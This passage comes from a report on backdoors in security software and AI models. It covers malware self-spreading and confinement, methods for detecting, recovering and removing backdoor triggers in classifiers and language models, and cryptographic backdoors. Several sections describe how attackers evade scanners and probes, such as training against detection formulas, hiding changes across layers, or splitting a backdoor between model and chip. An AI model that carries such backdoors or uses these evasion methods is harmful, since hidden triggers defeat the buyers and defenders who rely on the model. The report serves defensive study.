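NotPetya had no comparable target check. On 27 June 2017 its operators released it through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments attribute the attack to the Russian military. Inside each network, NotPetya took passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. It also spread using EternalBlue, a leaked exploit for a flaw in Windows. It then scrambled the computers' disks and displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data.

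NotPetya searched for machines to infect on internal networks rather than the whole internet, but it spread abroad because multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their business. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The drug maker Merck and FedEx's European delivery business also suffered heavy losses. A White House assessment later put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

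The operators clearly intended the malware to spread quickly inside each network, but it is harder to tell whether they wanted to hit companies abroad. The Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack the same day, which suggests that the operators had not planned for the malware to spread as far as it did. But nothing in the code confined the damage to Ukraine, so they were at least careless about where it spread.

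Microsoft had released a patch for EternalBlue in March, but patched machines were still exposed, because a single unpatched one could hold an administrator's password that worked on hundreds of them. NotPetya also checked which antivirus products were running and did not use its network exploits where it found certain Norton or Symantec programs. Its developers had evidently considered how particular defences would respond. A backdoor in one of those products could have let NotPetya use the exploits there too.

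NotPetya had no remote off-switch. Companies stopped it by unplugging their networks, and it also disabled the machines it was spreading from. Researchers found that NotPetya would not run on a computer that already had a file with a certain name, but somebody had to put that file on each computer.

### Self-spreading packages

The worms that have troubled programmers since 2025 were designed to spread. Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025 on npm, a library of JavaScript packages, a week after attackers hijacked packages there through Josh Junon's account. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the credentials on that machine and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 500 affected packages.

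Some of those packages belonged to CrowdStrike, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). The worm had no particular target, but it still reached a company that protects thousands of others. CrowdStrike said its Falcon security software did not use the packages.

A package worm's reach depends heavily on whose credentials it finds. In August 2026, attackers took over one maintainer's account and started a related worm, ChainDrop, which compromised more than 430 packages with two billion monthly installs between them (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). Automation gives such worms more openings. Bloom Security estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, usually without anyone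 reviewing them. These figures exclude the additional packages that each one brings in (Help Net Security, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

CanisterWorm shows how little work it takes to make malware self-spreading. TeamPCP launched it on 20 March 2026, using npm credentials stolen through the Trivy scanner (Likhith, 2026, *CanisterWorm*). At first the spreading tool had to be run by hand, and one run put a backdoor into 28 packages in under a minute. About an hour later, the attackers published a version that looked for credentials on each victim's machine and spread by itself (Eriksen, 2026, *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise*). That version was probably a test, because it carried only the text "hello123" where the backdoor should have been.

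Defenders stop these worms by removing infected packages and cancelling stolen credentials, but this does not prevent another outbreak. The advisory *Shai-Hulud npm supply chain worm* (2025) records that npm shortened the life of its access tokens in October 2025, and that a second wave of Shai-Hulud began on 21 November.

How far such malware spreads depends heavily on how quickly it is detected. On 8 October 2026, researchers spotted a related worm in a package from Tensorlake, a company that provides isolated environments for AI agents, about 11 minutes after the attackers published it. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) puts the package's normal traffic at around 12,000 downloads a week. At that rate, there would be only about 13 downloads in 11 minutes.

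A shared scanner can also miss malware that other researchers already know about. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that four npm releases containing a previously documented Shai-Hulud program got past npm's malware scanning in September 2026. There is no sign that anyone had tampered with the scanner, but the case is still a useful comparison because its failure exposed everyone who relied on it, and a different company, Aikido, caught the malware.

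### How planners try to confine malware

In *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* (2017), the computer scientists Steven Bellovin and Susan Landau and the security scholar Herbert Lin say that an attacker can use a weapon with discrimination only if the attacker can direct it at chosen targets and it does little significant harm to anything else. They argue that careful design can meet both conditions, and that the attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008, Natanz and Sony Pictures did no significant damage beyond their targets.

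An essay in War on the Rocks similarly suggested that people may exaggerate the unintended consequences of cyberattacks, and that the effects may be temporary. NotPetya is a counterexample, but it does not refute Bellovin, Landau and Lin, who claimed only that an attacker can confine malware, and NotPetya's operators did not seriously try to.

The most important precaution is a target check, in which the malware compares its surroundings with what the attacker knows about the target and does no damage unless they match. A serial number is better evidence than a model name because it identifies a single device. The Gauss spyware, which researchers found in 2012, used a stronger check. Its developers encrypted part of the program with a key derived from details of the intended computer, so that part could not be read or run anywhere else.

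A target check limits damage but does not reduce R. Stuxnet had such a check, but it kept copying itself on computers that did not match. To reduce R, the attacker has to restrict the copying, for example by using a route that ends at the target's own boundary. Shamoon, which erased computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, spread through shared network drives, which largely kept it inside the company.

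Expiry dates and off-switches shorten an outbreak. An expiry date works without a connection, but an off-switch is more flexible because the attacker doesn't have to choose the time in advance. For example, the CanisterWorm backdoor checked an online address about every 50 minutes for a link to a program to run, and did nothing when the link led to YouTube. Its operators could pause it, or give every infected machine new malware, by changing that link.

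Someone who uses a backdoor in a malware classifier would have to put most of the limits on spread in the malware itself. The trigger does not restrict the malware to one target, because every copy of the classifier responds to it in the same way. The classifier normally receives only a file, with no information about which customer it is protecting. A network detector receives addresses and machine names, so an attacker might be able to train a backdoor that works on only one network. This is easier with a backdoor in ordinary code, which can look up the name of the network it is running on.

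An attacker with a valuable backdoor also has a selfish reason to be careful, as the SolarWinds intruders did. Each accidental infection gives somebody a sample that contains the trigger. The accident Hoffman describes therefore seems less likely to come from a patient state that wants to keep its access than from an attacker who is careless, in a hurry or about to lose the backdoor anyway.

### Where the limits fail

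Malware that checks for its target can still hit the wrong computers if the check relies on poor evidence. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that, during the weekend after CanisterWorm appeared, TeamPCP used the same online address to distribute a program that erased computers set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. Many Farsi speakers live outside Iran, so the language setting is poor evidence of location. If a matching computer had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together, the program would erase every machine in the cluster, including any in other countries. The program was active only briefly, and Eriksen told Krebs that there was no reliable way to know whether it had destroyed any data.

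Attackers can also identify the right machine but misjudge who depends on it. Bellovin, Landau and Lin give the example of a foreign ministry's mail server that a health ministry also uses. They add that damaging a system can cause more trouble than destroying it, because other systems may be built to cope with a lost connection but may not recognise when the data they receive is late or wrong. This is a particular worry with a defence that keeps running and reports no problems.

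Limits on copying can also be badly designed. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that checked whether a computer already had a copy. He expected administrators to fake the sign of a copy to keep the worm out, so he made it install itself one time in seven even when it found that sign. This was far too often, and copies piled up until computers stopped working. The worm reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet.

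An off-switch fails when the malware cannot reach it, as would have been the case on an isolated network like the one at Natanz. Defenders can sometimes use the switch themselves. In May 2017 the researcher Marcus Hutchins halted much of the WannaCry worm's spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. Some newer malware can do damage when defenders try to stop it. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Tensorlake worm monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen and, in some circumstances, could erase the victim's files if somebody cancelled one, which is the normal way to stop the worm.

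Anyone who captures a copy of the malware can remove all these limits, and malware, unlike a bomb, usually survives its use. Bellovin, Landau and Lin note that a handful of researchers at private companies took Stuxnet apart, mostly in their spare time. They also warn that defenders may find malware that an attacker has planted for later use, and that the attacker may never learn it was found.

Bellovin and his co-authors suggest two precautions. The part of the malware that breaks in can delete itself afterwards, so that investigators find only the rest. The attacker can also reveal the flaw once the operation is over, so that potential victims can repair it. This would help more slowly if the flaw were a backdoor in a model, since retraining a model takes longer than patching code. The security researcher Dave Aitel responded to an early draft of the paper in *A Peer Review of the Latest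 Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016). He objected that it put tools for spying and tools for attack under one definition, which confused its argument about proliferation.

Some criminals have recently encouraged reuse instead. In May 2026 TeamPCP published Shai-Hulud's source code with instructions and offered rewards for attacks that used it. GitHub removed the original copies, but others had already appeared, and SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code* reports that attackers soon began modifying them. Each build of the worm also produces a different file, so a fingerprint of one build cannot be used to recognise the next.

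Someone who captured and reused malware written for a backdoored defence would also get a working trigger. They could delete the target check and the expiry date but keep the trigger, so the defence would still ignore the malware.

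## Can a buyer find or remove the backdoor?

Captured malware gives an investigator a working trigger to test products with. A buyer choosing a model usually doesn't know the trigger, or whether there is one, and an ordinary accuracy test won't tell them. Researchers have developed several kinds of method for this problem, each requiring the buyer to have something different.

| Method | What the buyer needs | What the buyer may get |
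|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | The training data | A list of suspicious examples |
| Searching for inputs that flip the output | The model and some ordinary inputs | A working trigger |
| Reading the model's internal activity | The weights, and a computer that can run them | A warning when an input sets off something unusual |
| Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original | Both sets of weights | Signs of abnormal changes, sometimes part of the trigger |
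| Retraining | The weights and clean data | A weaker backdoor, or none |

### How the methods work

Screening training data for groups of examples that share an odd feature and the same label can stop a backdoor before training starts. But clean-label poisoning is hard to spot this way, and the developer of a language model might have to find 250 documents in about 260 billion tokens. Buyers of finished models rarely see the training data, and the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples from it.

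Trigger inversion searches for input patterns that produce the backdoor's effect. A program adds different patterns to ordinary inputs and keeps those that most often push the model towards a chosen answer. If one tiny pattern makes the model label almost every malicious file harmless, the buyer has good reason to suspect a backdoor. With images, the program can adjust each pixel a little at a time. Text is harder to search because there is nothing halfway between two words, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token phrases.

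The usual tool for reading internal activity is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a running model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. The probe had an AUC above 99%, which means it ranked an input with the trigger above one without it more than 99% of the time. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

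A probe warns only when someone uses the trigger, so it can protect a running system but cannot show before purchase that a model is free of backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an attacker who knows about a probe could train the backdoor to avoid it. Detecting a trigger also does not necessarily provide a way to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch, though deleting certain other features suppressed the switch.

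### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme's final report is Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues' *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the programme's scenario, an agency has bought a finished model and has to decide whether to trust it without having seen the training.

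The evaluators, led by the US standards institute NIST, built 19,264 models in 27 sets and put backdoors in about half of the models. Research teams developed detectors on a published part of each set, then submitted them as packaged software. NIST ran the software on hidden models, on machines cut off from the internet, so nobody could solve the test by inspecting those models by hand. Later sets came with fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

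About 2,600 of the models did security work, such as recognising malicious PDF files and Android apps or spotting the traffic that controls a botnet. The evaluators planted clean-label backdoors in most of these, much like those in the EMBER experiments, but kept the triggers realistic. For example, they changed between 3 and 30 of the 135 properties that described each PDF and discarded any combination that could not exist in a valid file. While preparing the Android set, they tried some existing backdoor detectors on it. The best had an AUC of 0.87 overall (0.5 is guessing) but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger, so a detector with a good average can be close to useless against a particular attacker.

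Two approaches did best in the programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked well on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but its performance fell sharply on large ones. Trigger inversion takes much more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

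Neither approach transferred easily to a new kind of model. A detector that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work. False alarms were also a persistent problem, because a badly trained model that always gets one category wrong can look tampered with. Models also learn "natural" triggers, such as grass in the background of a picture of a cow. Attackers can exploit these too, so an alarm about one can still be useful.

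Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection obsolete. However, only 194 (about 1%) of the programme's 19,264 models were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion weights. The programme provides strong evidence about small classifiers, including many malware detectors, but much weaker evidence about the models that now search code for flaws.

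### Recovering triggers from language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner, built at Microsoft, that looks for backdoors in language models. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, then collects what the model writes under 510 different settings. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned examples, with the trigger in them.

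The scanner then picks out recurring strings and tries each one as a trigger. It looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and it writes something different from what it otherwise would. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor.

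The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

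The buyer needs the model files but doesn't need to know the trigger. The last step needs a way to score bad behaviour, and the researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Somebody would have to write a measure of omissions to catch a code scanner that fails to report certain flaws. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) advises buyers to treat the backdoor scanner as one layer of defence and warns that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

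Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts the model produced was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used simpler settings than Microsoft did and only the first part of Microsoft's method, so the result casts doubt on the premise but does not show how well the whole scanner works. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

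*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery on a larger scale, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion weights. It assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the original model. One of the behaviours was labelling a dangerous request "safe", which resembles a malware classifier passing a malicious file. Methods that improve a phrase step by step never found a planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are phrases that make a model misbehave without using its backdoor.

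Testing tokens one at a time was cruder but worked better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they made the model misbehave. The trigger came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, this shows only that a buyer could often recognise a one-token trigger on reaching it. Trying every pair of those tokens would mean testing about 576 million candidates, so the method is impractical for longer phrases. A high rank was also sometimes meaningless. On one model, 97% of the random tokens also changed "unsafe" to "safe".

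### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, worked on language models that choose from a fixed set of answers, as an alert sorter does. In a model that judges film reviews, words like "captivating" legitimately push the answer towards "positive", and they bury the trigger in any list of suspects. The method therefore gives each candidate phrase z the score:

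J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

M is low when the phrase moves other reviews strongly towards the suspected answer. C is high when the phrase does this by making the model's internal state resemble that of a genuinely positive review, and λ sets how much C counts. The most suspicious phrase has the lowest J. In one poisoned model the trigger was "Tell me seriously", and "seriously" ranked 830th by M alone and second by J.

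The researchers used four models with up to about 4 billion weights and two triggers, that phrase and the rare token "mb". In the main tests, the full search detected at least 9 of every 10 backdoored models and flagged at most one of 10 clean ones. On the largest model, it recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the longer triggers and all 20 of the short ones. The buyer needs the weights and about 50 clean examples. The full search took around 23 hours for a model of 0.6 billion weights on one high-end processor. A version that detects a backdoor without identifying the trigger took 20 minutes.

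An attacker can get past this method with a trigger that does belong. Li and colleagues trained ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", and both versions of the search missed all ten. This choice made the trigger less precise, because other words of praise also worked as triggers, typically 42% of the time. An older filter that removes out-of-place words from the input still removed the trigger. In malware, the equivalent would be a trigger made from properties already common in harmless software, which was one of the two strategies in the EMBER study. It is unclear whether a similar filter would work on a program's properties.

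### Reading the trigger from the weights

Someone who buys a fine-tuned model often has a further advantage, because the original is public. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used this to recover triggers without ever running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a certain token, some weights that process that token early on must have changed in an unusual way. For each token k, the method calculates:

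σ(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model with the same origin, and x(k) is how the original model represents the token at that point. A large σ means that the change affects this token strongly. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, however, so Khilar converts the score to:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ and s are the average and standard deviation of that token's score among clean fine-tuned models. The buyer needs about six of these models, which don't have to share the suspect model's task.

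The method ranked a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, the top token was part of the real trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". The models were small, with fewer than 400 million weights, and there were six different trigger phrases across the 14. The models answered questions about capital cities, and the backdoor made them agree with a user's wrong suggestion.

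Khilar also tried to evade the method. The method still worked on 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the earliest layers untouched. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker kept the backdoor out of more layers and filled those layers with plausible-looking changes. It also failed when the attacker added the detection formula to the training as a penalty, and the backdoor still worked every time. An attacker who has read the paper can therefore evade the method easily. But attackers who planted backdoors before the paper appeared could not have prepared for it, so running new scanners on old models may be worthwhile.

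### Removing a backdoor

A buyer can't work out which weights to repair from the trigger alone. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

A buyer who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to ignore it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also removes backdoors that nobody has found. They took six models, with up to 8 billion weights and up to eight backdoors each, and trained them to ignore one trigger at a time. In one Llama model, removing a backdoor that made the model switch to German also suppressed one that made it switch to French. The same amount of training on clean text alone did not remove any backdoors. A defender could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and remove it, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

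However, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of other kinds. This matters for security because a backdoor that makes a classifier always answer "harmless" may be closer to that type than to one that changes the language of a response, although the experiment did not include a classifier.

Pruning gave mixed results in *ToxScreen*. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of certain components, the success rate of a backdoor that stopped models refusing harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10% or less, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general-knowledge test. A backdoor that made answers hostile was harder to remove. Its success rate fell from 46% to about 26% with the same amount of pruning. When they deleted nine tenths of the components, it rose to between 61% and 81%, and the models' knowledge scores were no better than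 guessing.

*PBP: Post-training Backdoor Purification for Malware Classifiers* (Nguyen et al., 2024) reports the best removal result for security models. A backdoor distorts the usual range of values inside each layer of a network, so PBP retrains the model on a little clean data while pulling those values back towards normal. With 1% of the training data, it cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to almost zero. It also worked on the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor, which protects only one author's malware. But the buyer has to obtain some trustworthy data. PBP also works by adjusting a particular kind of neural network layer, so it can't be used on classifiers made of decision trees, like the LightGBM model in the EMBER study.

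A buyer who tries to remove backdoors from every model as a precaution will also damage some models that had none. TrojAI's evaluators found that removal always reduces accuracy somewhat and never guarantees a clean model.

### A backdoor split between model and chip

All these methods assume that the backdoor is in the model. *HAMLOCK* (2026) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip that runs it. The attacker alters the model slightly so that a few of its artificial neurons produce unusually high values when the trigger is present. A malicious circuit in the chip detects those values and changes the final scores. The model itself contains nothing that turns the values into a wrong answer.

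On standard image tests the attack worked almost every time, and leading scanners that examine only the model missed it. The extra circuitry added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. A laboratory that tested the same weights on its own trusted chips would never see the wrong answer, even if it guessed the trigger. The attacker has to control both the model and the hardware, which rules out most criminals. The attack is more plausible for a state that can influence a manufacturer that sells both together as a security appliance.

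### Screening ten thousand models

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a company screens 10,000 models, of which five have backdoors, with a scanner that catches 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models. It will flag:

5 × 0.95 + 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 4.75 + 199.9 ≈ 205 models

About five of the 205 flagged models have backdoors, so a flagged model has only a 2.3% chance of having one. That is still about 46 times the chance for a model picked at random. There is also a 23% chance that the scanner has missed at least one backdoored model.

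The true false-alarm rate may be higher than the assumed 2%. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would get the same result about one time in 18. Testers would need about 150 clean models without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 2%. The fast version of the *CSO-LLM* search flagged one or two of 10 clean models, and at that rate it would raise between 1,000 and 2,000 false alarms here.

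The company can examine the 205 models more closely, but it shouldn't reject them all or accuse their suppliers. At the speeds reported in *CSO-LLM*, the fast search would take one processor about 139 days for all 10,000 models. The full search would take about 27 years for all of them but about 200 days for the 205, and the company can divide that work among many processors. Larger models would take longer.

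If the full search identifies a trigger, the company can add it to malware that the model normally catches. If the model then lets the malware through, it has a serious flaw, whether or not someone planted it. For the other models, starting with those that guard the most important systems, the company can check each file's hash against the original developer's and ask the supplier how it trained the model. A second scanner also helps, but less than multiplying the two scanners' false-alarm rates would suggest if both react to the same harmless quirks.

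### Open weights, hosted models and sealed products

A buyer with open weights can use every method except screening the training data, and can install a probe that monitors the model in use. Buyers who adapt a model should scan it again afterwards, because the BadBone backdoor evaded several scanners and becomes active only after adaptation. Even full access doesn't guarantee that a buyer will find a backdoor, since cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can detect certain specially constructed ones.

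Customers of a hosted model can only send inputs and read the answers, so they can't use Microsoft's scanner or a probe, though the provider could. The token search from *ToxScreen* would work in principle, but testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts would take 3.6 million requests, and the provider might well block them as an attack. The result would also apply only to the version tested. An easier precaution is to keep a record of the model's inputs. If an intruder gets through, investigators can resend the recorded input and remove parts of it until the answer changes, which may isolate the trigger.

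The buyer of a sealed product may not know which model it contains. Some customers could reverse-engineer the product, as Skylight's researchers did with Cylance's, but that takes skill and is impossible when the model runs on the vendor's servers. Customers can still test the whole product, including the model, code and chip, with their own malware, but this reveals a backdoor only if a sample contains the trigger. Running an unrelated supplier's product on the same files makes a backdoor easier to find, because investigators can start with the files that only one product blocks.

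## Can whoever plants a backdoor keep others from using it?

Hoffman's third claim was that another malicious party could discover a planted backdoor and use it. To prevent this, the planter has to make the backdoor work only with a key that they alone hold.

American intelligence officials call this kind of access "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told The Washington Post in 2013 that if exploiting a flaw takes a basement full of supercomputers, the agency may judge that no rival could do it and leave the flaw unrepaired. The same reasoning applies to a planted backdoor that needs a secret key.

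Whoever plants a backdoor can lose this exclusive access in at least four ways. Somebody else may discover the flaw independently, or watch it in use and copy the method. A thief or a disloyal employee may take the key. An intruder may alter the backdoor so that it accepts the intruder's key instead.

### Dual EC and the Juniper firewalls

Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. Dual EC is a method of generating them that NIST published as a US standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. The sum of s copies of P is written sP. A computer can quickly calculate sP from s, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from sP.

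The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs most of one coordinate of the point sQ, then takes the same coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the two points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then:

d·(sQ) = s·(dQ) = sP

An eavesdropper sees all but 16 bits of the coordinate and can try the 65,536 possibilities for the rest. An eavesdropper who knows d can multiply the right candidate by it to get sP, which contains the generator's next secret number. From then on, they can predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys.

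Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in 2007, without claiming that anybody knew d. In 2013 The New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and built in the weakness. NIST withdrew Dual EC the following year. For about six years, any cryptographer could see where a backdoor might be, but this did not help anyone who lacked d.

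Exclusive access failed at Juniper Networks, which used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls from 2008 with its own Q. In 2012 intruders changed that Q in Juniper's source code, and Juniper sent the altered software to customers in its normal updates. It did not find the change until December 2015. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway and colleagues (2016) put their own Q into the same software and showed that they could then decrypt recorded traffic. A second generator should have scrambled Dual EC's output, but a programming error kept it from running. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Juniper had adopted Dual EC at the Pentagon's insistence and that investigators linked the intruders to the Chinese government.

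The intruders could choose their own d, calculate a matching Q and replace one 32-byte constant, without having to work out anybody else's secret number. If anybody knew the d for Juniper's original Q, the change locked them out. The firewalls still worked, and their random numbers still looked random.

The NSA also supplied the "seed" numbers behind a set of elliptic curves that the US standardised in 2000, and never explained where they came from. Some people suspected that it had searched for seeds that gave curves only it could break. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. This makes a deliberate search, and therefore a backdoor in those curves, much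 less plausible.

### Athens and EternalBlue

In 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how they did it. The telephone exchanges Ericsson made for Vodafone Greece included wiretapping functions for the police, but Vodafone had not bought the separate program that operators use to request and record wiretaps. The intruders installed software that called the functions directly, so there were no records of the taps. The operation was discovered after an update to the intruders' software interfered with the delivery of text messages.

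Ericsson had not hidden the wiretapping functions, so they were not a backdoor in this report's sense. However, the intruders could use them without going through the separate program that controlled access. Someone who designs a backdoor with strong access controls also has to make sure that others cannot bypass them.

EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that helped NotPetya spread, is the best-known case of theft. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, apparently after the NSA warned the company. The WannaCry worm was using EternalBlue by May. The public still doesn't know who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the NSA's tools.

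At least one other group may have obtained related tools by watching the NSA use them, without a theft or a leak. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye had used a variant of an NSA tool in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers first appeared. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely captured network traffic from an NSA attack and built its own version.

### How often do others find the same flaw?

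EternalBlue exploited a programming mistake, which anyone could have found on their own. Two 2017 studies estimated how often different people independently find the same flaw, and their estimates differ by a factor of about three.

Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, examined more than 200 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws they used stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of them. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android. They estimated that a second party independently finds 15–20% of flaws within a year.

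If these rates stayed constant, the chance of a flaw being rediscovered within five years would be 25% at RAND's rate and 56–67% at the higher rates. A planner who accepted RAND's rate could reasonably keep a flaw secret, while one who accepted the higher rates could reasonably disclose it.

The studies probably differ mainly because they counted different flaws. RAND's came from skilled people who looked for flaws that would last. The flaws in the other study had already been reported to the software's developers, often because many researchers were examining the same popular programs with similar tools, sometimes for a reward. Such flaws are probably easier to find. RAND could also count a flaw as rediscovered only if somebody disclosed it, so its figures leave out any rival agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. For someone worried about spies, 5.7% is therefore closer to a minimum.

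Both figures also predate AI systems that find flaws in bulk, so the rate for ordinary flaws is probably higher now.

Neither estimate applies directly to a planted backdoor. Researchers rediscover programming mistakes because they look in the same places for the same kinds of error. They have no such reason to try an invented trigger phrase, although the scanners described in the last section sometimes recover one. If the backdoor needs a long random key, guessing it is practically impossible.

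### A backdoor that checks a signature

A planter can't keep others from using an ordinary poisoned trigger, because anyone who captures it can copy it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a planter could prevent this, and precisely defined two properties that a planter would want.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Write C for the honest model, B for the backdoored one, and A for a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then, for every efficient A:

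|Pr[A(B) = 1] − Pr[A(C) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here ε is a number that becomes negligible as the key gets longer. In the weaker version of this property, the test can only send inputs and read the answers. In the stronger version, it also has access to all the weights.

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing it used does not help anyone use it on a new input. The paper's example is a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank, then secretly sells applicants small changes to their profiles that guarantee approval. With a non-replicable backdoor, the company could sell a change to one applicant without enabling them to get their friends approved.

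Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which produces a signature for a message, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not make one. The planter treats each input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer the planter wants, and a string of bits σ with room for a signature. The backdoored model is:

B(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature of w and y

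B(w, y, σ) = C(w, y, σ) otherwise

The model contains only the public key. To use the backdoor, the planter chooses y, signs w and y with the private key, and writes the signature into σ. An ordinary input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

The backdoor is non-replicable because an observer who used signed inputs, however many, to produce a new one that works would have forged a signature, which a secure scheme makes infeasible. For the same reason, even someone who has all the weights cannot find a single input on which B and C differ, so trigger recovery fails.

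For malware, this would remove one of the dangers of capture, because deleting the target check from captured malware would change w and invalidate the signature. But the definition does not cover reusing the same input, so an unaltered copy of the malware would still get past every customer's classifier. And a classifier that reads only some properties of a file can check a signature only over those properties, so a thief might be able to change the rest.

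Someone who inspects the model may still discover the backdoor. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a version for image classifiers that hides the message and signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels. A separate component checks the signature and, if it is valid, replaces the network's answer. Because the network is unchanged, this is a code backdoor, and an engineer who listed the product's parts would find a signature checker with no legitimate purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build the checker as a shallow neural network, which would look more natural among the weights, but they could not prove that this hides it.

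### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works on an older type of model called random Fourier features, which classifies an input x by the sign of:

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and each bᵢ is a random shift. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

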